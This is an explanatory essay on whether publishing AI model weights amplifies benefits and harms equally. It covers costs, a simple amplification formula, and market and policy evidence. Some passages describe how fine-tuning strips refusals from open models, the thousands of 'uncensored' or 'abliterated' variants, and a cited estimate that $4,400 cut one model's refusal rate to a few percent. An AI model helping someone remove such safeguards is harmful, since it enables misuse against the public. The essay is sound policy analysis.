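# Why releasing a model's weights amplifies both its benefits and its risks, and where the effect is asymmetric

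## Model weights and what changes when they are published

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In an open-weight model, anyone can download them. People who have the weights and the model's code can run the model on their own machines, study it and change it, and the developer can no longer stop them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a service the developer controls. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, run on closed models.

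Open-weight language models have multiplied since Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and so have arguments about them. Supporters expect publishing weights to bring more research, competition and innovation, while critics expect it to help people spread disinformation, run scams or build biological weapons. A common view is that publication amplifies both a model's good and bad effects. Whether it amplifies them equally depends partly on what changes when a developer publishes the weights.

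### From a file of weights to a running model

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer's software adjusts them using a great many examples. The weights encode what the model has learned, according to a 2024 report on published weights by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Engineers also call them parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models range from less than one billion to nearly three trillion parameters.

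The file does nothing until someone loads it into a computer's memory and runs code that applies the numbers in the right order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Rounding each weight to 8 bits, a technique called quantisation, halves that figure but sometimes reduces quality. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, about 123 gigabytes at the longest length it accepts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 16-bit version needs twelve data-centre processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $25,000. Together they would cost about $300,000, before servers, electricity and maintenance.

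Smaller models need much less powerful hardware. Willison (2025) ran versions of two open-weight models, with 30 billion and 106 billion parameters, on a laptop. The largest models are starting to run on desktop computers, though only expensive ones. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total. This is easier because the model uses only 42 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so the computers must hold all the weights in memory but read only a small part at a time. Without suitable hardware, a model can run too slowly to be useful. The newsletter Understanding AI described a hobbyist who ran a compressed version of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of more than a trillion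 parameters, on a personal computer at half a token per second.

Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a chat page, or their software sends text to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API). The host runs the model, returns the answer and usually charges by the token. In early 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the customer had no hardware to buy. Open-weight models are also available this way. Meta named seven outside services that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Customers of these services have much the same experience as customers of a closed model, but they could also download the weights and stop using the service.

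When people download a model's weights, they don't get all of its safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself, so that it refuses certain requests, and place others around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several of the external kind, including filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that lets a developer cut off malicious users. A download contains only what is in the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, to make it sturdier "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the model card quoted in Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. The company also advised anyone deploying the model to add their own guardrails.

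### Open weights, open source and the range of access

*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), by Katie Steen-James of the Open Source Initiative, divides a model into weights, code and training data. The Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, calls a model open source only if it comes with the weights, the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. People often use the term more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded. Weights alone are enough to run a model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a small amount of data, to change its behaviour or skills. But they are not enough to find out where a behaviour came from. Researchers who worked with Olmo, a fully open model, inserted new information into its training data and observed how the model memorised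 and forgot it, which nobody outside the developer could have done with the weights alone.

Few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes permissive licences, which let anyone use, modify and sell a model, from custom ones that add conditions. Muse Spark Open has a custom licence, which requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement before deploying it, and every user to accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert observes that almost nobody has complied with such branding rules and that the licence has not been tested in court. A ban on harmful use is also weak because the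 people it targets are the least likely to follow it.

A developer has more options than keeping a model secret or giving everything away:

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | A model still in testing |
| Selected customers | Send requests, after approval | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Public chat page or API | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune through the service | GPT-4 |
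| Weights for approved recipients | Run and alter the model, under agreed terms | LLaMA, as first offered in 2023 |
| Open weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Muse Spark Open |
| Weights, code and data | Also retrace and repeat the training | Olmo |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the publication of a model's weights as the critical boundary. Until then, the developer can update filters, watch for abuse, withdraw a customer's access or switch the model off. Some developers use staged release, widening access gradually so that problems can emerge before each further step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. At the most open end of the range, Ai2, the research institute behind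 Olmo, announced a week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026.

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models in late 2026, above all Alibaba (the Qwen series), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM). In mid-October Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese models ahead of the best Western one, excluding two released that same week, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam from the American company Reflection. France's Mistral then published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. The best open-weight models match the scores of closed ones two to five months later, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as summarised by 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*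 (2026).

### Five properties of an open-weight model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor or moderate use. The paper derives both the benefits and the risks of publication from these properties, which is possible because each is neutral in itself. Solaiman and colleagues found the same pattern in practical details such as cost. Free computing credits help a researcher without funds but can also help a criminal, and high running costs deter both.

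Once a developer shares a model's weights, it has little control over who gets them. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within weeks the weights had leaked and anyone could find a copy. A student with no budget and a scammer banned from every hosted service can now obtain the same files. Kapoor and colleagues note that people may still lack the expertise or computing power to make much use of them, and download figures suggest that these limits matter. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. These figures probably understate the reach of the big models, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

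Popular models have many local and specialised versions because developers can customise published weights. NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, which two researchers adapted to the language and culture of Taiwan. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals if it uses different examples, and whoever does this can share the altered model. The difference from closed models is one of degree. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its service, and researchers have used fine-tuning to strip protections from GPT-4. But the developer of a closed model decides which methods to offer and can withdraw them.

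A hospital, the usual example of local use, can run an open-weight model on an on-site server to summarise patient records without sending them to an outside company. Banks have similar reasons to keep data in-house. A local model can also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline. Local use gives the same privacy to someone drafting fraudulent letters on a home computer.

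A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Mistral, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so it had no central server to switch off if it changed its mind. Even when weights are on an ordinary website, removing the page only stops new downloads from that site and leaves existing copies in place. This is useful to scientists because companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody outside can repeat an experiment that relied on one, whereas a downloaded copy gives the same model for as long as someone keeps it. However, any flaws also remain in those copies. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, which, as Tse and colleagues observe, works only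 where people choose to install it.

Finally, the developer of an open-weight model does not, by default, see how people use it. A company that hosts a model can notice when a customer asks for thousands of fake bank messages and close the account. It can also put a hidden mark in every image the model makes so that others can recognise the image as artificial, but a person running the weights at home can leave the mark out. Some legitimate work, however, requires a model without such controls. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Park and colleagues, who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, in 2022 and needed a model without safety filters because most closed services would have suppressed the output.

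How much oversight disappears depends on where the model runs. Hosting companies such as Together know which models their customers use, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. NTIA adds that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. This control weakens as large models move onto private machines. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, already fits on two desktop computers.

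## The argument that release amplifies both good and bad uses

None of the properties that set open-weight models apart favours good users over bad ones, which is why many people expect publication to enlarge a model's good and bad effects together. Their argument has four steps:

1. While a developer controls access to a model, that control holds back some harmful uses and some beneficial ones.
2. Publishing the weights removes the control and lets people adapt the model.
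3. Both kinds of use therefore grow.
4. A more capable model has more of both to enlarge.

A single control can hold back both good and bad uses. A company that closes its service to a whole region prevents misuse there but, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, also stops everyone else in the region from benefiting. Filters sometimes block harmless requests too, and legitimate users give up on the service as a result. Publishing the weights lifts these restrictions for everyone who can run the model.

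### Who makes the argument

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open weights help people build on a model for many purposes and, "by the same mechanism", help malicious users remove its safeguards and adapt it for harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also pairs breakthrough research and wider access with the irreversibility of release. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards at MIT, called the benefits "really hard to overstate", because open-weight models spread power and make much safety research possible. He then listed the ways in which they escape control.

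Several authors also expect both effects to grow as models become more capable. Kapoor and colleagues expect more capable models to open new markets but also to offer more scope for misuse, such as more persuasive and better targeted disinformation. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, expect a major technical advance to bring more risks and more opportunities.

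People can accept that release amplifies both good and bad uses and still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights. Eiras and colleagues conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, even for future systems that are far more capable. They think openness would make such systems safer by helping researchers align them with human intentions and by maintaining a balance of power. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that openness has done more good than harm for most software and AI so far. But they argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because they could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

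Yarin Gal and Casper went further in a 2025 commentary in *Nature*, arguing that models anyone can adapt bring large opportunities and even larger risks. Seger and colleagues suggest that risks might grow more than benefits because attackers can remove safeguards and study open weights for weaknesses, and because fixes take a long time to develop. They also think developers could provide many of the benefits in less risky ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access.

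But "larger risks" could mean either that an open model does more harm than good or that publication multiplies the harm more than the good. Simple arithmetic shows that these claims are separate and that neither is enough to decide whether a developer should publish.

### A small model of the choice

Let B be the total benefit people get from a model while it stays closed, and H the total harm, measured in the same units. Publishing the weights multiplies B by an amplification factor kB, and H by a factor kH. If kB is 2, for example, people get twice as much benefit from the model with open weights as they would if it stayed closed.

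On balance, the closed model is worth B − H and the open one is worth (kB × B) − (kH × H). Release is better when the open model is worth more, which simplifies to:

(kB − 1) × B > (kH − 1) × H

The left side is the benefit that release adds, and the right side is the harm it adds. Nobody can measure faster research, lost privacy and lost lives in one unit, so the formula is only an aid to thinking.

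If the two factors are equal and greater than one, they cancel out and the condition becomes B > H. Publication then enlarges the existing balance, so it is worthwhile for any model that does more good than harm. This is the simplest argument for open weights, but it depends on the factors being equal.

Suppose instead that release raises the benefit by 30% (kB = 1.3) and quadruples the harm (kH = 4). These numbers are invented, as are those in the table.

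| Benefit if closed (B) | Harm if closed (H) | Added benefit (0.3 × B) | Added harm (3 × H) | Net effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| 150 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 150 | 20 | 45 | 60 | −15 |

Release amplifies harm far more than benefit in every row, but it is still the better choice in the top row because the closed model does so little harm. With these factors, release is better whenever the closed model's benefit is more than ten times its harm. That ratio is 20 in the top row, exactly 10 in the middle row and 7.5 in the bottom row.

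The top and bottom rows could also describe two generations of a model. The newer one does 50% more good but four times as much harm, so restriction becomes the better choice even though the factors are the same. Publishing a model could therefore be a mistake even if the developer was right to publish its predecessor.

In the bottom row, the open model still does much more good (195) than harm (80), a balance of 115. But the closed model would have had a balance of 130. So a good record for an open-weight model doesn't prove that publishing it was the best choice.

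A large amount of harm doesn't prove that publishing a model was wrong. The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year, on average across the possible outcomes, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It still concludes that the benefits are bigger, because open-weight models would reduce larger risks later on, above all the risk of people losing control of AI systems. That conclusion depends on how much openness reduces the later risk, which is at least as hard to estimate as the number of deaths. Tse and colleagues considered whether open weights instead make loss of control more likely, and found no substantial evidence that they do.

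The harm factor could even be below one, meaning that release reduces total harm. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that developers lose control of released weights, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that open models let many teams find and fix security flaws. If this defensive work prevents more harm than the release enables, release is the better choice even if it adds no other benefit.

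### How much a developer's control holds back

Millions of people already use closed models through chat pages and APIs. If these services meet most of the demand, releasing the weights adds little benefit. Suppose kB is only 1.05. For a model with a closed benefit of 100 and a closed harm of 5, release then adds only 5 in benefit, and a doubling of the harm would cancel this out.

But closed models already cause harm too, so publishing weights also adds less harm than it otherwise would. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites recent work which found that many harms stem more from models' availability and capability than from their openness, and that widely available closed models also enable misuse at scale. Solaiman and colleagues report that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code, and that some people consulted popular chat services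 when planning terrorist attacks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes models that might enable serious misuse if their weights are released from models that might pose major risks however developers deploy them. For the second kind, H is already large, so keeping the weights private would leave much of the danger in place.

There is also evidence that developers' controls prevent some uses that people want. Casper searched Hugging Face for models labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning they had been modified to stop refusing requests, and found about 7,000. People would have little reason to make these if closed services gave them everything they wanted. The number shows demand for unrestricted models, but it doesn't measure the harm they do, since a novelist tired of refusals might download the same model as a criminal.

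### What people need besides the weights

Publishing weights makes a model available, but people may still be unable to use it. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release from access, and divide access into three parts. Resourcing is whether people can afford the hardware and running costs. Technical usability is whether they have the skills to use the model, or an interface that makes those skills unnecessary. Utility is whether the model does what they need, such as working in their language or handling images as well as text.

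They applied this framework to four leading models in early 2025: Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, which have open weights, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are closed. All four had a chat page, an API and some form of fine-tuning for customers. Open weights did not guarantee a low price. Llama cost $16 per million output tokens through outside hosts, slightly more than Claude, while GPT-4 cost $30 and DeepSeek $1.10. Running DeepSeek v3 independently required eight data-centre processors, which cost about $256,000 in total, so its cheap hosted service was more useful than its free weights to someone with little money.

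A good interface can matter as much as a low price. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on an image model. People have used these apps to make intimate images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included children. Most of these users could not have set up the underlying model themselves. Better interfaces also help doctors and teachers with no technical background. Similarly, a model that is fluent in a less widely spoken language is useful to people who speak it and to anyone trying to defraud them, and few people may be monitoring abuse in that language.

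Usability could therefore affect a model's benefits and harms more than publishing its weights does. A closed model with a free, well-designed app may reach far more people, both those who would use it well and those who would misuse it, than an open one that needs a rack of processors. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who run models themselves, cites the criticism that even "maximally open" releases fail to democratise research and development because they still require hardware on the scale of a data centre. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also points to the costs of staff, management time and legal compliance, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

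The computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models also limit misuse, which Tse and colleagues therefore expect to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, only one team needs to strip out a model's safeguards or adapt it to a neglected language. Everyone else can then download the result.

Publishing the weights lets outsiders make a model easier to use, by building interfaces and smaller or altered versions that the developer never planned. The amplification factors may therefore be close to one on the day of release, when only a few organisations can run the model, and rise for years afterwards as outsiders do this work.

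### When release changes which uses occur

Releasing a model's weights can make new uses possible as well as increase existing ones. For example, some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, so outside researchers cannot do it under closed access. Modeling release as a multiplier would miss this benefit, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. It would also miss any harm that the developer's controls had completely prevented.

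The opposite mistake is to count a use as new when it has only moved from a closed model to an open one. If a bank switches from a closed service to an open-weight model on its own servers, the benefit of release is only the improvement over the old service, such as better privacy or lower costs, and not the whole value of the bank's AI system. The same applies to a scammer who switches to an open model and sends just as many messages as before.

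A single factor can also hide a change in the kind of harm. Suppose a closed model causes 5 units of harm, 4 from scams and 1 from attacks on hospitals. One release might quadruple both, to 16 and 4. Another might leave harm from scams at 4 and raise harm from the attacks to 16. Both releases have a kH of 4 and a total harm of 20, but they call for very different responses. A safer method is to estimate the effects of each important use separately, with and without release, and then add up the differences.

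The model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic ones with few resources, and both from defenders spread across many organisations. Withholding weights delays a group only until it finds an adequate substitute, such as stolen weights or a foreign model.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the model is worth q to the group, release adds q × e^(−λt) to its expected capability at that time. In one of Commey's examples, q is 1 for everyone, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, release adds about 0.82 to the adversaries' capability but only 0.22 to the defenders',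 because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. If the rates were reversed, defenders would gain more. Opportunistic adversaries, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly the full value.

Commey then weighs these gains together with wider benefits, such as privacy and competition, and with the cost of being unable to recall the weights. The model compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

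| Policy | Share of combinations in which it comes out best |
|---|---|
| Publish at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% |
| Publish at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions for illustration, so these shares are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations. The shares are more useful for showing which assumptions change the result. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases where Commey assumed the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% where he assumed the most. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grew. As in the simple formula, the answer depends on how large the benefits and harms are, as well as on who gains more from publication.

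### What changes as models become more capable

The worked example kept the factors fixed while the model improved, but capability may change the factors too. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider "safety gap", the difference between a model's ability to cause harm with and without its safeguards. Since people can strip the safeguards from open weights, a wider gap would raise kH. In the top row of the table, release gained 30 and lost 15. If kH rose from 4 to 8, the loss would become 35 and release would no longer be worthwhile, even though B and H had not changed.

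Other changes have the opposite effect. The most capable models are usually the most expensive to run, which limits both good and bad uses until hardware becomes cheaper. Society can also get better at coping with the risks. Tse and colleagues argue that a model too dangerous to publish at one time could be acceptable at another, depending on defences such as better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Seger and colleagues also expect some models that are too risky at first to become safe to publish later.

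So the fourth step of the argument is plausible, but it doesn't imply that more capable models are always worse candidates for release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, and that even this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, urges researchers and policymakers to stay open to evidence for and against the possibility that some models pose large risks if deployed in certain ways.

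### Where benefits and harms may grow unequally

There are four main reasons why publication might amplify one side more than the other:

- When a developer gives up control, malicious users may gain more freedom than legitimate ones, because recall, monitoring and safeguards exist mainly to restrain misuse.
- Attackers may be able to put a published model to use faster than defenders can, or defenders may gain more because they were the ones who lacked access before.
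- The benefits may consist of many ordinary gains, while the harms include a small chance of a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
- Closed services may be able to provide much of the benefit without publication, while other models and tools may already make much of the harm possible.

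## Which benefits grow, and what limits them

Publishing a model's weights helps most with uses that closed services cannot offer, such as research on a model's internal calculations, and least with those they already offer well, such as drafting emails. Most benefits people expect from open weights fall between these extremes.

### Research that needs the weights

Through an API, researchers see only a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, they can also record the numbers the model computes along the way, change some of them and see how the output changes. This is a basic method of interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Tse and colleagues add that some alignment research needs the same access.

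Outsiders can also run tests that a developer might forbid on its own service. A recent example appears in a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China. The report includes an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This result can help people decide how far to trust such safeguards, but criminals can also learn from it what removing them would cost.

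Open weights also let other scientists check a developer's claims about a finished model. But without the training data, they cannot easily tell whether the model did well on a test because the questions were in that data. The few fully open models avoid this problem. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

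Researchers often want to learn about the most capable models, which are usually closed. Studying an open model helps with this only if the closed ones work similarly. This is more plausible when open models are a few months behind than when several years behind.

### Adaptation and privacy

Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, which matters most where examples are scarce and no company expects to make a profit. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Under the broadcaster's licence, the communities that provided the recordings keep control of them. Sending the recordings to an outside company's fine-tuning service could weaken that control.

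Large companies adapt open models too. Airbnb uses a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and customised Qwen models help run an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb has never paid a Chinese developer for a model. But open models have not replaced closed ones there. Airbnb said its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

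Open weights fully guarantee privacy only for people who run the model on their own machines. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, contrasts the technical guarantee that open weights provide with a closed developer's promise of privacy. People who run the model through a hosting company still rely on a promise, although they can choose the company. Airbnb, for example, runs its Qwen models on the servers of American hosting companies, which keeps its customers' data away from Alibaba but not from the hosts.

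A rough measure of how much a company gains from an open model is how easily it could stop using it. DoorDash told the House committees that it had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. For those uses, the specific model adds little beyond the alternatives, though the best alternative may be another open model.

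### Lower prices

Any company with enough computing power can sell access to an open-weight model without having to recover the cost of training it. A closed model is available only from its developer and a few chosen partners. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared the two using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts. They found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3 and five offering Claude Sonnet 4, all five at the same price.

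In the summer of 2025, the usage-weighted average price was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. Competition between hosts probably explains only part of the price gap, because the correlation between an open model's price and its number of hosts was weak (−0.23).

Despite the low prices, most customers still chose closed models in 2025. That changed within a year, at least measured in tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers usage on its platform. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a similar service up to July, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, gives Vercel's figures for August.

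| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70% by October. The August figures imply that tokens from open models cost, on average, about an eighth as much as those from other models.

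Token counts exaggerate how widely people have adopted open models. AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task, accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% the previous December. Agents reread their earlier work at each step, so their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, while a person's contained about 3,500. A few companies that move busy agents to a cheap open model can therefore change the totals considerably. In June, open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

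Some of the growth also came from customers who switched models. In July, Google's share of the tokens that personal assistants used on Vercel fell by more than half, and DeepSeek gained most of what Google lost. Those customers already had an assistant, so the benefit to them was a lower bill.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much such savings were worth in 2025 by working out what users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that did at least as well on benchmarks. Extended to the whole market, their estimate was only 1.0% to 3.5% of total spending, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. Open models had few users at the time, and closed developers also sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. The savings are probably larger now that open models handle much more traffic.

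The same paper contains a much larger estimate, the $24.8 billion that customers could have saved in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed one they were using. This figure extrapolates from a platform with about 1% of the market, and customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as reliability or distrust of a foreign developer. But neither estimate counts the value of fine-tuning or any pressure that open models put on closed developers to cut their prices.

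The price advantage of open models shrinks among the most capable ones. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a capability index and cost 60% as much. Vercel's customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two of the strongest open models, as for DeepSeek's models.

Today's prices may not last either. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and depend on state investment and subsidised computing. Subsidies could make a closed model cheap too, so the part of the saving that comes from them is not a benefit of releasing the weights. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Companies that have downloaded a model can keep running it for the cost of the computing, but they may have to pay more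 for its successor.

### Models built on other models

Benefits would compound if each release made the next improvement easier. One team could adapt a model to medical language, for example, and another could then adapt that version to a particular hospital's records. Developers do a lot of this kind of work. Besides the many models built on Qwen, the AI Frontiers commentary counted more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama by August 2025. Gillin reports that Hugging Face now hosts more than three million models.

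These counts are a poor measure of how useful the derivatives are. They can include compressed copies, abandoned experiments and models altered to stop refusing requests. They can also leave out valuable derivatives that companies keep private. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, so it didn't have to pay to train one itself. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

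Rapid replacement limits how far these benefits can build up. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's service went through models that had not been on the service six months earlier. When a better base model appears, people who fine-tuned the old one have to repeat the work to benefit from it. They can reuse their training examples, tests and experience, but usually not the altered weights. Specialised models can last longer, since a farmer whose phone can already diagnose cassava disease may have little reason to replace the model every six months.

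Problems can spread through derivatives as well. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model could make many products fail in the same way. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

The original developer may learn little from this activity. A company that hosts its own model can see where the model fails and use that to improve the next version. When people use Composer 2, Anysphere is better placed than Moonshot to learn from their complaints. This could slow the improvement of open models, but developers that also host their models can still learn from their own customers. Vercel notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai all serve their own models at scale.

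### Power over what models may do

The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on AI they can only rent from a handful of companies. The developer of a closed model decides what it will refuse, who may use it and when to retire it. With open weights, users can make more of these decisions themselves. Tse and colleagues argue that this gives more people influence over how AI develops and how society governs it.

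A hosted model can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its users. In June 2026, an export-control suspension made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable on Vercel for three weeks. A downloaded model would have kept working. Competition between closed developers also offers some protection, since Vercel's customers can switch to another model by changing one line of code, but it helps less when a customer needs something that all those developers forbid.

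Open weights do much less to spread the ability to create new models. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that only a few well-funded companies may be able to train the most capable models, and that these companies may eventually stop publishing them. Companies that use Chinese models could come to depend less on American developers but more on Chinese ones, which is the House committees' main concern.

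People who run open models still need chips and usually a hosting company, and they often download the weights from a single website, Hugging Face. In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Cirrone, 2026, *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*). People can still copy the weights elsewhere, but the main supplier of the hardware that runs open models would also own the main site for downloading them.

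Access to AI is also uneven between countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Free weights can reduce the cost of a model, but they can't make up for a lack of computers or electricity.

### The cost of keeping open models behind the frontier

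In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, and released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future models closed. The AI Frontiers commentary criticised this emerging practice of publishing weaker models and keeping the best ones closed.

The commentary argues that the most capable models may become necessary for many useful products. If those models are all closed, people who need them will have to rely on a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt them. The commentary does not consider speculative dangers a good enough reason to accept this. It recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Governments could still require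 developers to get outside evaluations before release and to document their decisions.

How much the gap matters depends on how long it lasts and how much people need the missing capabilities. Mozilla put the delay at about 4.4 months in September 2026. It found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take up to eight hours, so many users would lose little by waiting. But some customers value the best models. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel's service for 30% of the tokens, at an average price 4.4 times that of other developers.

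The strongest reply is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, which is why Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models. If a developer first offers a new model as a closed service, the public loses a few months of the benefits that depend on open weights if the model proves safe, but the developer still has control of it if it proves dangerous. Waiting for good evidence before restricting release could mean waiting until the model has already caused harm.

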